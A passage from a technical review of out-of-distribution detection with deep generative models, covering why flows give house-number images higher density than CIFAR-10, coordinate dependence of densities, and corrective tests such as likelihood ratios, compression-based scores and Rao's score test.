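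| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet / CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| TinyImageNet / SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.99 |

The white-noise test beat the two-sided test on five of the six pairs when it used the networks' predictions, and linear predictions improved its results further on every pair but the first. The linear predictions correspond to a single multivariate normal distribution fitted to the pixels. Used as a density model, that distribution shows the same reversal as Glow, with an AUROC of 0.02 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so the reversal is not unique to neural networks. Wang and colleagues think the geometry of high-dimensional probability may explain the reversal better than a defect in the networks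 does, although other researchers dispute that typical sets are the cause.

The success of a linear method also shows that correlations between neighbouring pixels are enough to tell most of these pairs of image sets apart. A high AUROC therefore doesn't prove that a detector can distinguish images by subject, such as a frog from a house number. Wang and colleagues built a harder comparison from CIFAR-10 and the CIFAR-100 classes that do not overlap with it. Both sets come from the same source, so their textures are similar even though their subjects differ. The AUROC of the white-noise test fell to 0.58 with the network and 0.60 with linear predictions, about the same as the two-sided test. The linear version reached 0.84 when they applied it to the reconstruction errors of a VAE.

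On another set of artificial images, which differed even less in content, the white-noise test no longer consistently beat the others. Wang and colleagues conclude that it may be best to develop OOD tests for each problem separately, using whatever is known about the likely outliers.

### Checking every coordinate of the noise

Bomatter and colleagues return to the array z that a flow computes from an image, but they check more than its length. If z follows the standard normal distribution, its 3,072 coordinates are like 3,072 independent draws from one bell curve, so a single image supplies a large sample. Their method makes two checks:

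- The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the sorted coordinates with the standard normal distribution. It would immediately flag the array with one coordinate of 55.4 and 3,071 zeros.
- The power spectrum measures how strongly each repeating pattern is present in the coordinates. For white noise, its standard deviation equals its mean. A ratio well above 1 means that the coordinates are correlated.

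They convert each statistic to its quantile among held-out ordinary images and use the larger of the two quantiles as the outlier score.

With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, the AUROC was 0.946 for SVHN and 0.671 for CelebA. The typicality test on the same flow scored 0.790 and 0.421. On the other four pairs, the AUROC was at least 0.91. On 19 kinds of damage to CIFAR-10 images, the average AUROC was 0.85, against 0.69 for the typicality test. The typicality test was better at detecting changed contrast, with an AUROC of 0.69 against 0.60.

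The checks still depend on how well the flow turns ordinary images into noise. Large patches of plain background stay visible in z, even for images from CIFAR-10 itself, and the Anderson–Darling statistic then flags those images. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network's design is the cause. An ordinary photograph of an aeroplane against a clear sky could therefore be wrongly flagged, as happens with the typicality test.

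## What no density test can do, even with a perfect model

The image experiments so far all used fitted models. Two papers from 2021 instead examine what a test could achieve with the true density of the ordinary data. Le Lan and Dinh show that the density at an input depends on the coordinates used to describe it, which are often chosen arbitrarily. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that every test of single inputs fails to detect some kinds of out-of-distribution data, but they attribute the known failures on images to errors in the fitted models.

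### The same object in different coordinates

One can describe a place on a map by its distances east and north of a landmark, or by its distance and direction from that landmark. A perfect classifier of places would give the same answer with either description. Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data and model capacity, an anomaly detection method should likewise flag the same inputs after a continuous and invertible change of coordinates.

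Density tests violate the principle. If y = f(x) is such a change and J is the Jacobian of f, the change-of-variables formula behind normalizing flows gives

p_Y(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|.

The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f pushes them together, so a nonlinear f can reverse which of two points has the higher density.

For example, suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre, and the side length x has density 2x. The area of a face is x², so its density is 2x/(2x) = 1. The volume is x³, and its density is 2x/(3x²) = 2/(3x). The table compares a small and a large cube.

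| Measured quantity | Density for a 0.10 m cube | Density for a 0.99 m cube | What a 5% HDR test flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side length | 0.20 | 1.98 | Sides below 0.224 m |
| Face area | 1.00 | 1.00 | Nothing |
| Volume | 6.67 | 0.67 | Sides above 0.975 m |

An inspector who measures side lengths would flag the small cube, while one who measures volumes would flag the large one, even though both use the exact density. Each accepts the smallest possible region, but the first measures its size in metres and the second in cubic metres. The HDR test is the best test if OOD inputs are uniform in the chosen coordinates, and cubes that are uniform in side length are not uniform in volume. Choosing the coordinates therefore amounts to an assumption about OOD inputs.

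Ordinary image processing also involves nonlinear changes. Image files usually store a brightness b as roughly b^(1/2.2), which spreads out the dark shades. For two uniform images of 3,072 numbers, one with brightness 0.1 and the other 0.9, converting from physical to stored brightness lowers the log density of the dark image relative to the bright one by about 3,700 nats. That is more than the 2,290 nats by which the log density of SVHN images exceeded that of CIFAR-10 images under Glow. The relative shift would be much smaller between images with a similar mix of shades.

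### Coordinates that produce any ranking

Le Lan and Dinh show how far such changes can go. Under mild conditions, one can replace each coordinate by its cumulative probability given the earlier ones:

z_d = P(X_d ≤ x_d | x₁, …, x_{d−1}).

A normalizing flow can map the data to uniform noise, instead of normal noise, on a cube with sides of length 1. The density is then 1 everywhere on the cube, so every surprisal is 0, and so is the entropy. The HDR test and the two-sided typicality test therefore accept every input.

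Other coordinates can give every point any density one likes. Let s(x) be the desired density, which must be continuous and stay above some positive number. Keep all coordinates except the last, and replace that one by

z_D = ∫ p(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt, from 0 to x_D.

The determinant of the Jacobian is p(x)/s(x), so the new density is p(x) / (p(x)/s(x)) = s(x). Suppose s is 0.1 inside a small ball of ordinary inputs and 1 everywhere else. If the ball holds less than half of the probability, both tests treat the inputs in the ball as the most anomalous and everything outside it, including every real outlier, as normal. Le Lan and Dinh warn that a malicious person could use this construction to manipulate a detector without changing the model.

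The paper also gives an example in ordinary pixel coordinates, using 15,625 randomly drawn pixels. Nearly all are close to black, with each colour channel between 0 and 10. About 16 are white, with channels between 255 and 256, and one or two are dark grey, with channels between 10 and 11. Most people would pick out the white pixels as anomalies. But the black pixels are spread over a volume of 1,000 and the white ones over a volume of 1. Since white pixels have a 1/1,001 share, both groups have a density of about 0.001. (The paper prints this share as 1001⁻³, which doesn't match its reported densities.) The grey pixels have a density of 0.0001, so both tests flag only those. They are the rarest, but they look almost the same as the black ones.

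The problem remains even when the overall distribution is held constant. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh show how to swap the densities of any two points without changing the distribution. They map the data to a uniform distribution, rotate a small region so that the two points trade places, and map everything back. A flow that turns ordinary images into perfect normal noise could therefore send a given outlier to the centre, to the shell or far outside it.

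Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely choose coordinates to sabotage a detector, but they note that cameras, image processing and resizing all transform images in ways that nobody designed for anomaly detection. A stronger objection is that the formula applies only to continuous quantities, yet PixelCNN also shows the reversal, and it gives each image a probability that relabelling the 256 shades can't change. Le Lan and Dinh respond that a discrete description also involves choosing which inputs to count as the same. For example, rounding 256 shades to 16 merges many slightly different images into one and adds their probabilities, which can change the ranking.

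In *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) measured how switching between coordinates that physicists use changes which events have the lowest density. They simulated particle collisions and described each by the masses of its two main jets. Because masses vary over a wide range, physicists often take their logarithms, which multiplies the density by the product of the two masses. The team fitted normalizing flows to both versions and flagged the 1% of events with the lowest density in each. The two selections agreed on only about 20% of events. These densities are estimates, so fitting errors may explain part of the disagreement.

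In a simpler experiment, ordinary data followed a normal distribution with mean 0 in each of two dimensions, and the anomalies had mean 1. The flow detected the anomalies reasonably well. It did no better than chance after Kasieczka and colleagues converted each coordinate to its cumulative probability, and worse than chance after they replaced x with tanh(x + 2). In the tanh coordinates, the density of ordinary data peaks where x ≈ 2, so the anomalies tend to lie closer to the peak than ordinary data. A classifier trained to tell ordinary data from a mixture with 10% anomalies did equally well in all three coordinate systems, because it estimates a ratio of two densities, in which the Jacobian cancels.

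### Every score has blind spots

Zhang and colleagues consider any test that computes one score from a single input and flags the input if the score falls in some range. The test can use full knowledge of the ordinary distribution P. They prove that, unless the score almost always identifies the input uniquely, the test detects some other distributions no better than chance.

Moving probability only between inputs with the same score leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. Suppose P, the distribution of ordinary inputs, gives four possible inputs probabilities of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and the score is the probability. An OOD source that produces the first input 80% of the time and the third 20% of the time has the same distribution of scores as P. Any threshold then flags the same share of OOD inputs as of ordinary ones, so the AUROC is 0.5.

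Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a standard normal distribution in two dimensions. They build two OOD sources from its samples:

- The first flips the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs, so that all points end up in two of the four quadrants.
- The second moves each point to the diagonal line where both coordinates are equal, keeping its distance from the centre.

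Neither change affects the density, which depends only on the distance from the centre. The density test therefore cannot detect either source, and neither can the typicality test, since its score is a function of the density. But a score based on whether the coordinates are equal would detect every point from the second source. The best score for the first source would have an AUROC of only 0.75, because half of the ordinary points lie in the same two quadrants.

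The theorem still applies when a test uses more measurements, because the test has to combine them into one decision. Adding measurements moves the test's blind spots, but the theorem does not imply that these contain anything a user is likely to meet. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers should specify which OOD distributions a test is meant to detect, and that comparing tests makes little sense otherwise.

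### When a wrong model beats the true one

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. Zhang and colleagues prove that if an OOD source can produce inputs in the support of the ordinary data, every test makes some errors. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Ordinary data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Flagging everything above 1 minimizes the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates, but it still flags 16% of ordinary inputs and misses 16% of OOD inputs.

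In this example, the true density is not the best score. Suppose the model is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an adjustable centre μ. The table shows how well this model fits and how well its density separates the two sources.

| Centre μ of the model | Extra surprisal on ordinary data (nats) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 0 (true) | 0 | 0.855 |
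| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 |
| −2 | 2.0 | 0.921 |

The models centred at 1 and −1 fit the ordinary data equally well, but the one at 1 is useless for detection, while the one at −1 beats the true density. Li and colleagues point out that detection is best as μ goes to minus infinity, even though the fit becomes infinitely bad. In that limit, the test flags large values of x, which is the best possible test for these two distributions.

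Zhang and colleagues give a general recipe for such models. If ordinary data have density p and OOD data have density q, take

p_θ(x) = (1/C) · p(x)/q(x),

where C makes the total probability 1, provided that such a C exists. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on p_θ gives the highest detection rate at every false-alarm rate.

In an image experiment, they also found that a worse fit can improve detection. To have a known true density, they treated a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the source of ordinary data. They trained a second Glow for only 50 epochs on 40,000 samples from the first and used CelebA's face images as the OOD data. The second model had an average surprisal of 3.67 bits per dimension on new samples, compared with 3.45 for the first, but its AUROC was 0.98 instead of 0.96. Its errors raised the surprisal of faces more than that of ordinary samples. The gain is small,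 and the experiment covers only one OOD dataset.

Zhang and colleagues find these consequences so implausible that they doubt the supports of real image sets overlap. But detection can be almost perfect even when supports overlap. In 3,072 dimensions, normal distributions with standard deviations of 1 and 0.9 have the same support, yet the two-sided test practically never misses samples from the second. It also isn't strange that a wrong model can outperform the perfect one on a particular OOD source, since it may do worse on another. The model centred at −1 has an AUROC of only 0.5 if the OOD data are centred at −2.

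### The case against the typical set

Nalisnick and colleagues justified the typicality test by noting that the typical set is small and holds almost all of the probability. Zhang and colleagues object that other sets have the same two properties. Their example resembles the earlier coin that usually lands heads, where the all-heads sequence is the most probable but is not in the typical set. Replacing a single sequence with 900 heads in that set with the all-heads sequence keeps the set the same size and slightly increases its probability. The original reasoning would then justify flagging the removed sequence and accepting the all-heads one.

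The typical set's distinguishing property is that its members are almost equally probable. Zhang and colleagues see no reason why OOD detection should require it.

Li and colleagues add that one can measure typicality in different ways. Samples from the standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions lie close to the shell, and their coordinates average close to 0. By that average, the centre is perfectly typical. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 lies exactly on the shell, but its average is 55 standard deviations above 0. They conclude that the choice of measurement depends on which differences matter to the user.

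The typicality test may still be useful despite these arguments. Zhang and colleagues expect it to work better than a density test when a model wrongly gives OOD images a very high density, because the surprisal of those images is then far from the training data's average. On this view, the test compensates for a flaw in the model, so its success with house numbers does not show that their true density is high.

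### Do the image sets overlap?

Zhang and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports, because they would not expect even infinitely many samples from the CIFAR-10 distribution to include a house number. They acknowledge that this assumption can't be tested. If it holds, the true density is zero at every house number, and a density test with a perfect model makes no mistakes on this pair. Changing the coordinates would not alter that, because a density of zero stays zero. The reversal would then come entirely from estimation error.

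A model can give OOD inputs too much probability with almost no effect on its training loss. Zhang and colleagues imagine a million ordinary inputs, all equally likely, and 10,000 OOD inputs that never occur. If a model moves 1% of the probability to the OOD inputs, spread evenly, each of them becomes more probable than any ordinary input, but the surprisal of ordinary inputs rises by only about 0.01 nats from 13.8155. With 100 OOD inputs, moving 0.01% is enough, and the surprisal rises by about 0.0001 nats.

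The earlier Glow results suggest how small the error could be for real images. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave SVHN images about 707 nats more surprisal than the Glow trained on SVHN did. A mixture of a good CIFAR-10 model and the SVHN model would give them about the same surprisal as the CIFAR-10 Glow did if the SVHN model had a weight of e⁻⁷⁰⁷, or about 10⁻³⁰⁷. Such a mixture would practically never generate an image of a house number, and no measurement on CIFAR-10 images could reveal the SVHN component.

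Ordinary training does little to prevent this. Maximum likelihood penalizes a model without limit for giving zero density to inputs that do occur, but barely penalizes it for giving a little probability to inputs that don't. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, to raise the probability of FashionMNIST images while lowering that of MNIST digits. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, and the average log-likelihood of held-out FashionMNIST images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. The network, like the flow that Kirichenko and colleagues trained similarly, can therefore represent a model that avoids the reversal and fits the ordinary data almost as well.

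Le Lan and Dinh question the assumption of disjoint supports. Even slight Gaussian noise in the images makes the density positive everywhere, so their constructions apply. They also argue that intuition about high-dimensional geometry has misled people before, and that we often cannot rule out that anomalies occur within the ordinary distribution. They think the problem would remain even if the density were estimated perfectly.

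The argument from noise is weaker than it looks. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness step, and an OOD image differs from the nearest noise-free ordinary image by ten steps in each of its 3,072 numbers. The noise gives the OOD image a positive density, but its log density is about 150,000 nats below the peak around that ordinary image. A change of coordinates could reverse this ranking only by stretching volume around one image relative to the other by a factor of more than about e^150,000, far beyond what any normal image format does.

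### What evidence could settle the dispute

Neither better scores on held-out data nor a classifier that separates the two image sets perfectly can settle this question. Held-out scores are insensitive to such tiny errors, and two distributions can be easy to tell apart even when one lies where the other's density is highest.

By Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's formula, a perfect CIFAR-10 model gives house numbers a lower average log-density than CIFAR-10 images only if the KL divergence of the house-number distribution from the CIFAR-10 distribution exceeds the difference in their entropies. That difference is about 3,000 nats per image, as estimated with the two Glow models. If that estimate is right and the CIFAR-10 distribution includes house numbers with a probability above about 10⁻¹³⁰⁰, even a perfect model would give house numbers the higher average. People selected the CIFAR-10 images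 from a huge online collection, and the chance that they let a house number through by mistake is surely larger than that. The assumption of disjoint supports therefore depends on whether such mistakes count as part of the CIFAR-10 distribution, which we can't determine from 50,000 training images.

Glow was trained on far too few images to estimate such small probabilities. As Zhang and colleagues say, the densities it gives to house numbers come from extrapolation, so they may not be the true ones. But correcting the extrapolation might not remove the reversal.

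A more informative experiment would use images whose exact density is known. Researchers could generate them with a program whose random choices and noise have known probabilities, train a flow on them, and compare the AUROCs of the flow and the exact density on the same OOD images. If only the flow failed, estimation error would be the cause, but if the exact density also failed, better models would not help. Repeating the comparison with brightness encoded differently would measure how much the coordinates matter.

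Zhang and colleagues' experiment with Glow as the true source is close to this design. The exact density worked well, but the only OOD images were faces. It would very probably fail on house numbers, because Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 give house numbers a much higher density than this source gives its own samples (3.45 bits per dimension). An exact density can therefore produce the reversal. Zhang and colleagues could answer that Glow gives every image a positive density, while the true distribution of photographs may not.

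Wang and colleagues note that some energy-based models, which learn a density without its normalizing constant, give the usual OOD images a lower density. This suggests that the reversal depends partly on the type of model. But their own experiments indicate that these models' densities can be inaccurate at OOD inputs, so the correct ranking may not reflect the true density.

### Rare is not the same as foreign

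Li and colleagues start from the probability that an input x is OOD, which is what a user wants to know. By Bayes' rule, this probability increases with the ratio of OOD density to ordinary density, the same ratio that the Neyman–Pearson lemma uses. A model of ordinary data supplies only the denominator. For a related reason, Andi Zhang (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, denies that the reversal is a paradox. He lists the belief that density should be lower on OOD data as one of the falsehoods, and considers the ratio of two densities the principled test.

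Li and colleagues give an example in which the density is accurate but measures something irrelevant to the task. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, and half of the pictures show dogs. If all breeds of the same animal are equally common, each cat breed is 100 times as common as each dog breed. A model that captures these frequencies will assign a much lower density to a typical dog than to a typical cat. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, all the false alarms could be dogs, in which case the test would reject a tenth of all dogs and no cats. The differences between breeds don't matter if the aim is to detect other animals and objects.

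They recommend modelling a coarser description that keeps only the attributes needed to tell ordinary inputs from OOD ones, such as "dog" or "cat" in this case. The right description depends on what the user regards as OOD, and may be hard to specify even when the user has decided that. Le Lan and Dinh add that even if a description contains only relevant information, an invertible change of its coordinates can produce any ranking of the inputs by density.

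Li and colleagues also tested whether better-fitting models detect OOD inputs better. They computed features of ImageNet images with a standard classifier, ResNet-50, and fitted a mixture with one normal distribution per class. They gradually replaced the fitted covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary and correlate. As the fit worsened, the AUROC for images of unfamiliar classes steadily improved. They also tested RealNVP flows of different sizes trained on CelebA, using CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The worst-fitting flows detected OOD inputs poorly, but beyond some point a better fit lowered the AUROC.

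These results show that a model that fits ordinary data better does not reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs better, which is consistent with both sides of the dispute over image sets. The results concern fitted models, so they do not show how well the true density would work.

Li and colleagues found the same with a modern image generator, the Diffusion Transformer, trained on ImageNet to generate images of 256 by 256 pixels. They used its diffusion loss as the outlier score. This loss measures how well the model removes noise, and it approximates a bound on the log density. The score worked fairly well on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, but failed badly on a collection of textures such as stripes. The model often reconstructed the texture images accurately after noise was added, although it had never trained on that collection. It had evidently learned to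 restore simple patterns by learning to restore photographs, so a low loss did not mean that an image resembled its training images.

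## Tests that compare two densities or add other measurements

Dividing one density by another removes the dependence on coordinates that Le Lan and Dinh criticized. Let p(x) be the density of ordinary data and g(x) a background density, which describes what unusual inputs or irrelevant features look like. After an invertible change of coordinates y = f(x), the change-of-variables formula divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels:

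p_Y(y) / g_Y(y) = [p(x) / |det J(x)|] / [g(x) / |det J(x)|] = p(x) / g(x).

In the earlier factory example, the cubes' side lengths x have density 2x. If the background density is uniform in side length between 0 and 1 metre, the ratio of the two densities is 2x. For volume, the densities at a cube of side x are 2/(3x) and 1/(3x²), so the ratio is still 2x. A 5% test on the ratio therefore flags cubes with sides below 0.224 metres, whether the inspector measures side length or volume.

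If g is the true density of the OOD inputs, flagging the inputs with the lowest ratio is also the best possible test, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. But users rarely know g, and a wrong guess can make the test worse than using the density of ordinary data alone. Suppose ordinary data are standard normal and the background is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The log ratio is 2 − 2x, so the test flags large values of x. Its AUROC is 0.921 if the OOD inputs are centred at 2, as assumed, but only 0.079 if they are centred at −2. Using the density of ordinary data alone gives an AUROC of 0.855 in both cases.

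The ratio also removes the entropy term that gives simple images a high density. If OOD data have density q, their average surprisal is H(q) + KL(q‖p) under p and H(q) + KL(q‖g) under g. Subtracting one from the other gives

E_q[log g(X) − log p(X)] = KL(q‖p) − KL(q‖g).

The test works on average if this difference is larger for OOD data than for ordinary data. It can fail if the background fits the OOD data much worse than it fits the ordinary data.

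### A background from mutated data

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) arrived at the ratio through a problem in genomics. A classifier that identifies bacteria from DNA sequences will be given many from species outside its training data, since an estimated 60% to 80% of sequences belong to unknown bacteria. They trained an autoregressive network on known bacteria and found that its density barely separated them from newer ones, with an AUROC of 0.626. The density depended heavily on GC-content, the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria. An unfamiliar sequence could therefore get a high density because of its GC-content, even if it contained no pattern typical of the known species.

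Their method assumes that an input consists of two independent parts, a background x_B and a semantic part x_S that carries the distinctive patterns. They train a second network of the same design on corrupted data, in which each letter changes to a random other letter with probability μ. The corruption should destroy the patterns but keep the general composition. The score is

LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x) ≈ log p_θ(x_S) − log p_θ₀(x_S),

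where θ₀ denotes the background network and a low value marks an input as OOD. The approximation holds if both networks assign the same density to x_B.

For example, suppose an ordinary sequence has 90 background letters, each with probability 0.4 under both networks, and 10 letters that form a known pattern, each with probability 0.9 under the main network and 0.3 under the background network. An unfamiliar sequence has 90 background letters with probability 0.5 and 10 other letters with probability 0.3, and both networks assign it these same probabilities. Its log density under the main network is −74.4, higher than the ordinary sequence's −83.5, but its log ratio is 0, compared with 11.0 for the ordinary sequence.

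The mutations also make the background's letter frequencies more even. With μ = 0.15, a letter that made up 50% of the original data makes up 45% of the corrupted data, and one that made up 40% makes up 37%. If the background network learns these frequencies, the gap between the two log ratios shrinks from 11.0 to 8.5 nats. The mutation rate has to be high enough to keep the background network from learning the patterns, but low enough that it still learns the composition.

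Ren and colleagues usually found that rates between 0.1 and 0.2 worked best. They chose the rate using OOD examples from a different source than the test examples, such as NotMNIST when the test set was MNIST. For bacteria, they chose the rate using species discovered between 2011 and 2016 and tested on species discovered later. They also showed that simulated OOD data can replace real examples when choosing the rate.

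The ratio clearly outperformed the plain density in their image experiments, which used PixelCNN++. It performed much worse with Glow models, in results that *SCOPED* reproduces from earlier work by Heng and colleagues. Its AUROC was 0.064 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and averaged 0.524 over nine pairs of image sets. Evidently the background did not cancel in those models, so the method can't simply be transferred from one type of density model to another.

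### Compressed file size as the background

A general-purpose file compressor can also serve as the background. Compressors use short codes for common patterns, so a file that compresses to b bits has an implied probability of 2^(−b). Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, propose the score

S(x) = −(1/D) log₂ p(x) − L(x),

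where L(x) is the compressed size in bits per dimension. A high value marks an input as OOD. Suppose an ordinary photograph has a surprisal of 3.5 bits per dimension and compresses to 4.5, while a picture of a house number has a surprisal of 2.4 and compresses to 2.8. The house number has the lower surprisal but the higher score, −0.4 compared with −1.0.

The idea came from a strong link between an image's complexity and its density. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log density was below −0.9 across a dozen image sets. In a controlled test, Serrà and colleagues averaged the pixels of random noise over larger and larger blocks, and the log density rose steadily as the images became simpler. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms the same bias toward simple images in rectified flows, a recent relative of diffusion models.

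The table gives the AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, with the FLIF image compressor as the background.

| OOD data | Glow, density | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, density | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
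| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| Held-out CIFAR-10 | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The last row should be 0.5, because held-out CIFAR-10 images are not OOD. Serrà and colleagues used the training images as the ordinary data, so overfitting raises the Glow results. Part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 probably reflects whether Glow was trained on an image. PixelCNN++ overfitted less, and its corrected score barely distinguished CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10.

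The correction's only setting is the choice of compressor, but it can fail badly when the ordinary data are different. Bomatter and colleagues repeated the test with flow matching models and the PNG compressor. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.105 to 0.782. With CelebA as the ordinary data, it lowered the AUROC from 0.728 to 0.224 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.179 to 0.077 for SVHN. The flow's advantage over PNG was evidently greater on the unfamiliar images than on the faces it was trained on. PNG is not a neutral model of all images, and many other kinds of data have no suitable compressor.

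### Density of states estimation

Other researchers add more measurements of the same model instead of a second density. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compute several statistics T₁, …, T_k for every training input and estimate how common each value is. In statistical physics, the density of states counts the configurations that share a given value of some quantity, such as energy. With a kernel density estimate h_j for each statistic, the outlier score is

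−Σ log h_j(T_j(x)).

This generalizes the typicality test, which also flags values that are unusually high or low. Morningstar and colleagues illustrate the need for several statistics with the standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions. The centre's first coordinate is 0, which is ordinary for a sample. But its distance from the origin is also 0, while samples lie about 10 away, and its largest coordinate is 0, while a sample's largest is typically about 2.5.

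For a normalizing flow, the statistics are the log density and the two terms that sum to it, the log density of z and the log determinant. Suppose the two terms are normally distributed with equal spread among ordinary images. An unfamiliar image might have one term four standard deviations below its mean and the other four above. These deviations cancel in the log density, so a typicality test accepts the image. In the new score, each term adds 8 nats compared with an image whose terms are both at their means.

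Adding the logarithms treats the statistics as independent. An alternative is to fit a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around all the training values jointly. The method needs no OOD examples and works with an already trained model. Users set the threshold by choosing how many held-out ordinary inputs to reject.

Its results vary greatly between studies. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, *SCOPED* reports an AUROC of 0.995, but Bomatter and colleagues obtained 0.432 with their flow. The two studies used different density models and may have prepared the images differently. Enlarging small images blurs them, which makes them easy to tell from photographs with a higher original resolution. Bomatter and colleagues cite an experiment by Heng and colleagues on the same two datasets, in which another detector's AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when the larger images were shrunk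 instead.

### Adding Rao's score test

A trained model also provides the gradient of the log density with respect to its parameters θ. Over the data that the model fits, these gradients average to about zero. A large gradient for a new input means that refitting the model to that input would change the parameters substantially. Rao's score test, from 1948, turns this into the statistic

S(x) = ∇ log p(x|θ)ᵀ I(θ)⁻¹ ∇ log p(x|θ),

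where I(θ) is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how much the gradients normally vary.

The test can detect inputs whose density is too high. For a normal distribution in d dimensions whose only parameter is a shared standard deviation, fitted as 1, the gradient is ‖x‖² − d and the Fisher information is 2d, so S = (‖x‖² − d)²/(2d). S averages 1 for ordinary inputs, but it is 1,536 at the centre of a 3,072-dimensional distribution, where the density is highest.

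Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, combine this statistic with typicality. They rank each statistic among held-out ordinary inputs to get a p-value, then apply Fisher's method:

X² = −2(log p₁ + log p₂).

If the two p-values are independent, X² follows a chi-squared distribution with 4 degrees of freedom for ordinary inputs. Two p-values of 0.06 then combine to 0.024, so a 5% test flags an input that neither statistic would flag alone. But p-values of 0.04 and 0.90 combine to 0.16, so the test accepts an input that one statistic alone would flag. Both statistics come from the same density and may be correlated. Ranking X² among a further set of ordinary inputs would keep the false-alarm rate correct without assuming independence.

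Inverting the full Fisher matrix takes time cubic in the number of parameters, so Bergamin and colleagues replace the matrix with the identity or a diagonal estimate. Each input also needs its own gradient calculation, which is slow for large networks. They report that combining the two tests is more accurate overall than using either alone. Unlike density of states estimation, the combined test uses the expectation that both statistics will be larger for OOD inputs, and it needs no bandwidth for a kernel density estimate.

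Models with many internal densities allow a similar test on batches. A probabilistic circuit builds a distribution over all the variables from simpler distributions over groups of variables. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, collect the probabilities from many of these simpler distributions into a vector, average it over the batch, and measure how far the average is from its expected value under the model. They can calculate the expected value and variance exactly, so they need no held-out data to set an approximate threshold. But that threshold controls false alarms only for data drawn from the model, so an inaccurate circuit may flag ordinary batches too often. The method currently handles only discrete variables.

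### High density in a region of tiny probability

The region around an image can have a high density but a low probability if its volume is tiny, as happens at the centre of a high-dimensional normal distribution. Suppose the density around an ordinary image stays high over a distance of 1 in all 3,072 directions, which gives a volume of 1. Around an unfamiliar image, it stays high over a distance of 1 in only 100 directions and over 0.01 in the other 2,972, which gives a volume of about 10^(−5,944). Even if the density around the unfamiliar image is 10^5,000 times as high, the probability of its region is only about 10^(−944) times that of the ordinary region.

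The number of directions in which the density extends like this is the local intrinsic dimension. It tends to be low for simple images, because few independent changes to a simple image leave it simple. Bomatter and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Kamkari and colleagues to combine an image's density with an estimate of this dimension. A high density then counts as evidence that an image is ordinary only if the local dimension is also high enough. A low local dimension could explain how a model can give images of house numbers a high density but almost never generate one.

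With a normalizing flow, the estimate comes from the Jacobian of the map from noise to images, which gives the number of directions in which a small change to the noise visibly changes the image. For an image of 3,072 numbers, this matrix has about 9.4 million entries. Bomatter and colleagues consider the calculation feasible for Glow but too computationally demanding for current flow matching models.

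### The score-curvature ratio

Diffusion models supply cheaper measurements of the same kind of geometry. *SCOPED* uses the score, the gradient of the log density, together with the curvature κ(x), the negative sum of the log density's second derivatives:

T(x) = ‖∇ log p(x)‖² / κ(x).

For a smooth density that falls to zero at large distances, integration by parts shows that the numerator and the denominator have the same average over samples from p. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ in every direction, the score is −x/σ² and the curvature is d/σ², so

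T(x) = ‖x‖² / (dσ²).

Samples concentrate on a shell where ‖x‖² is close to dσ² and T is close to 1. In 3,072 dimensions, the standard deviation of T is only 0.026. T is 0 at the centre, so a two-sided test would flag a point there.

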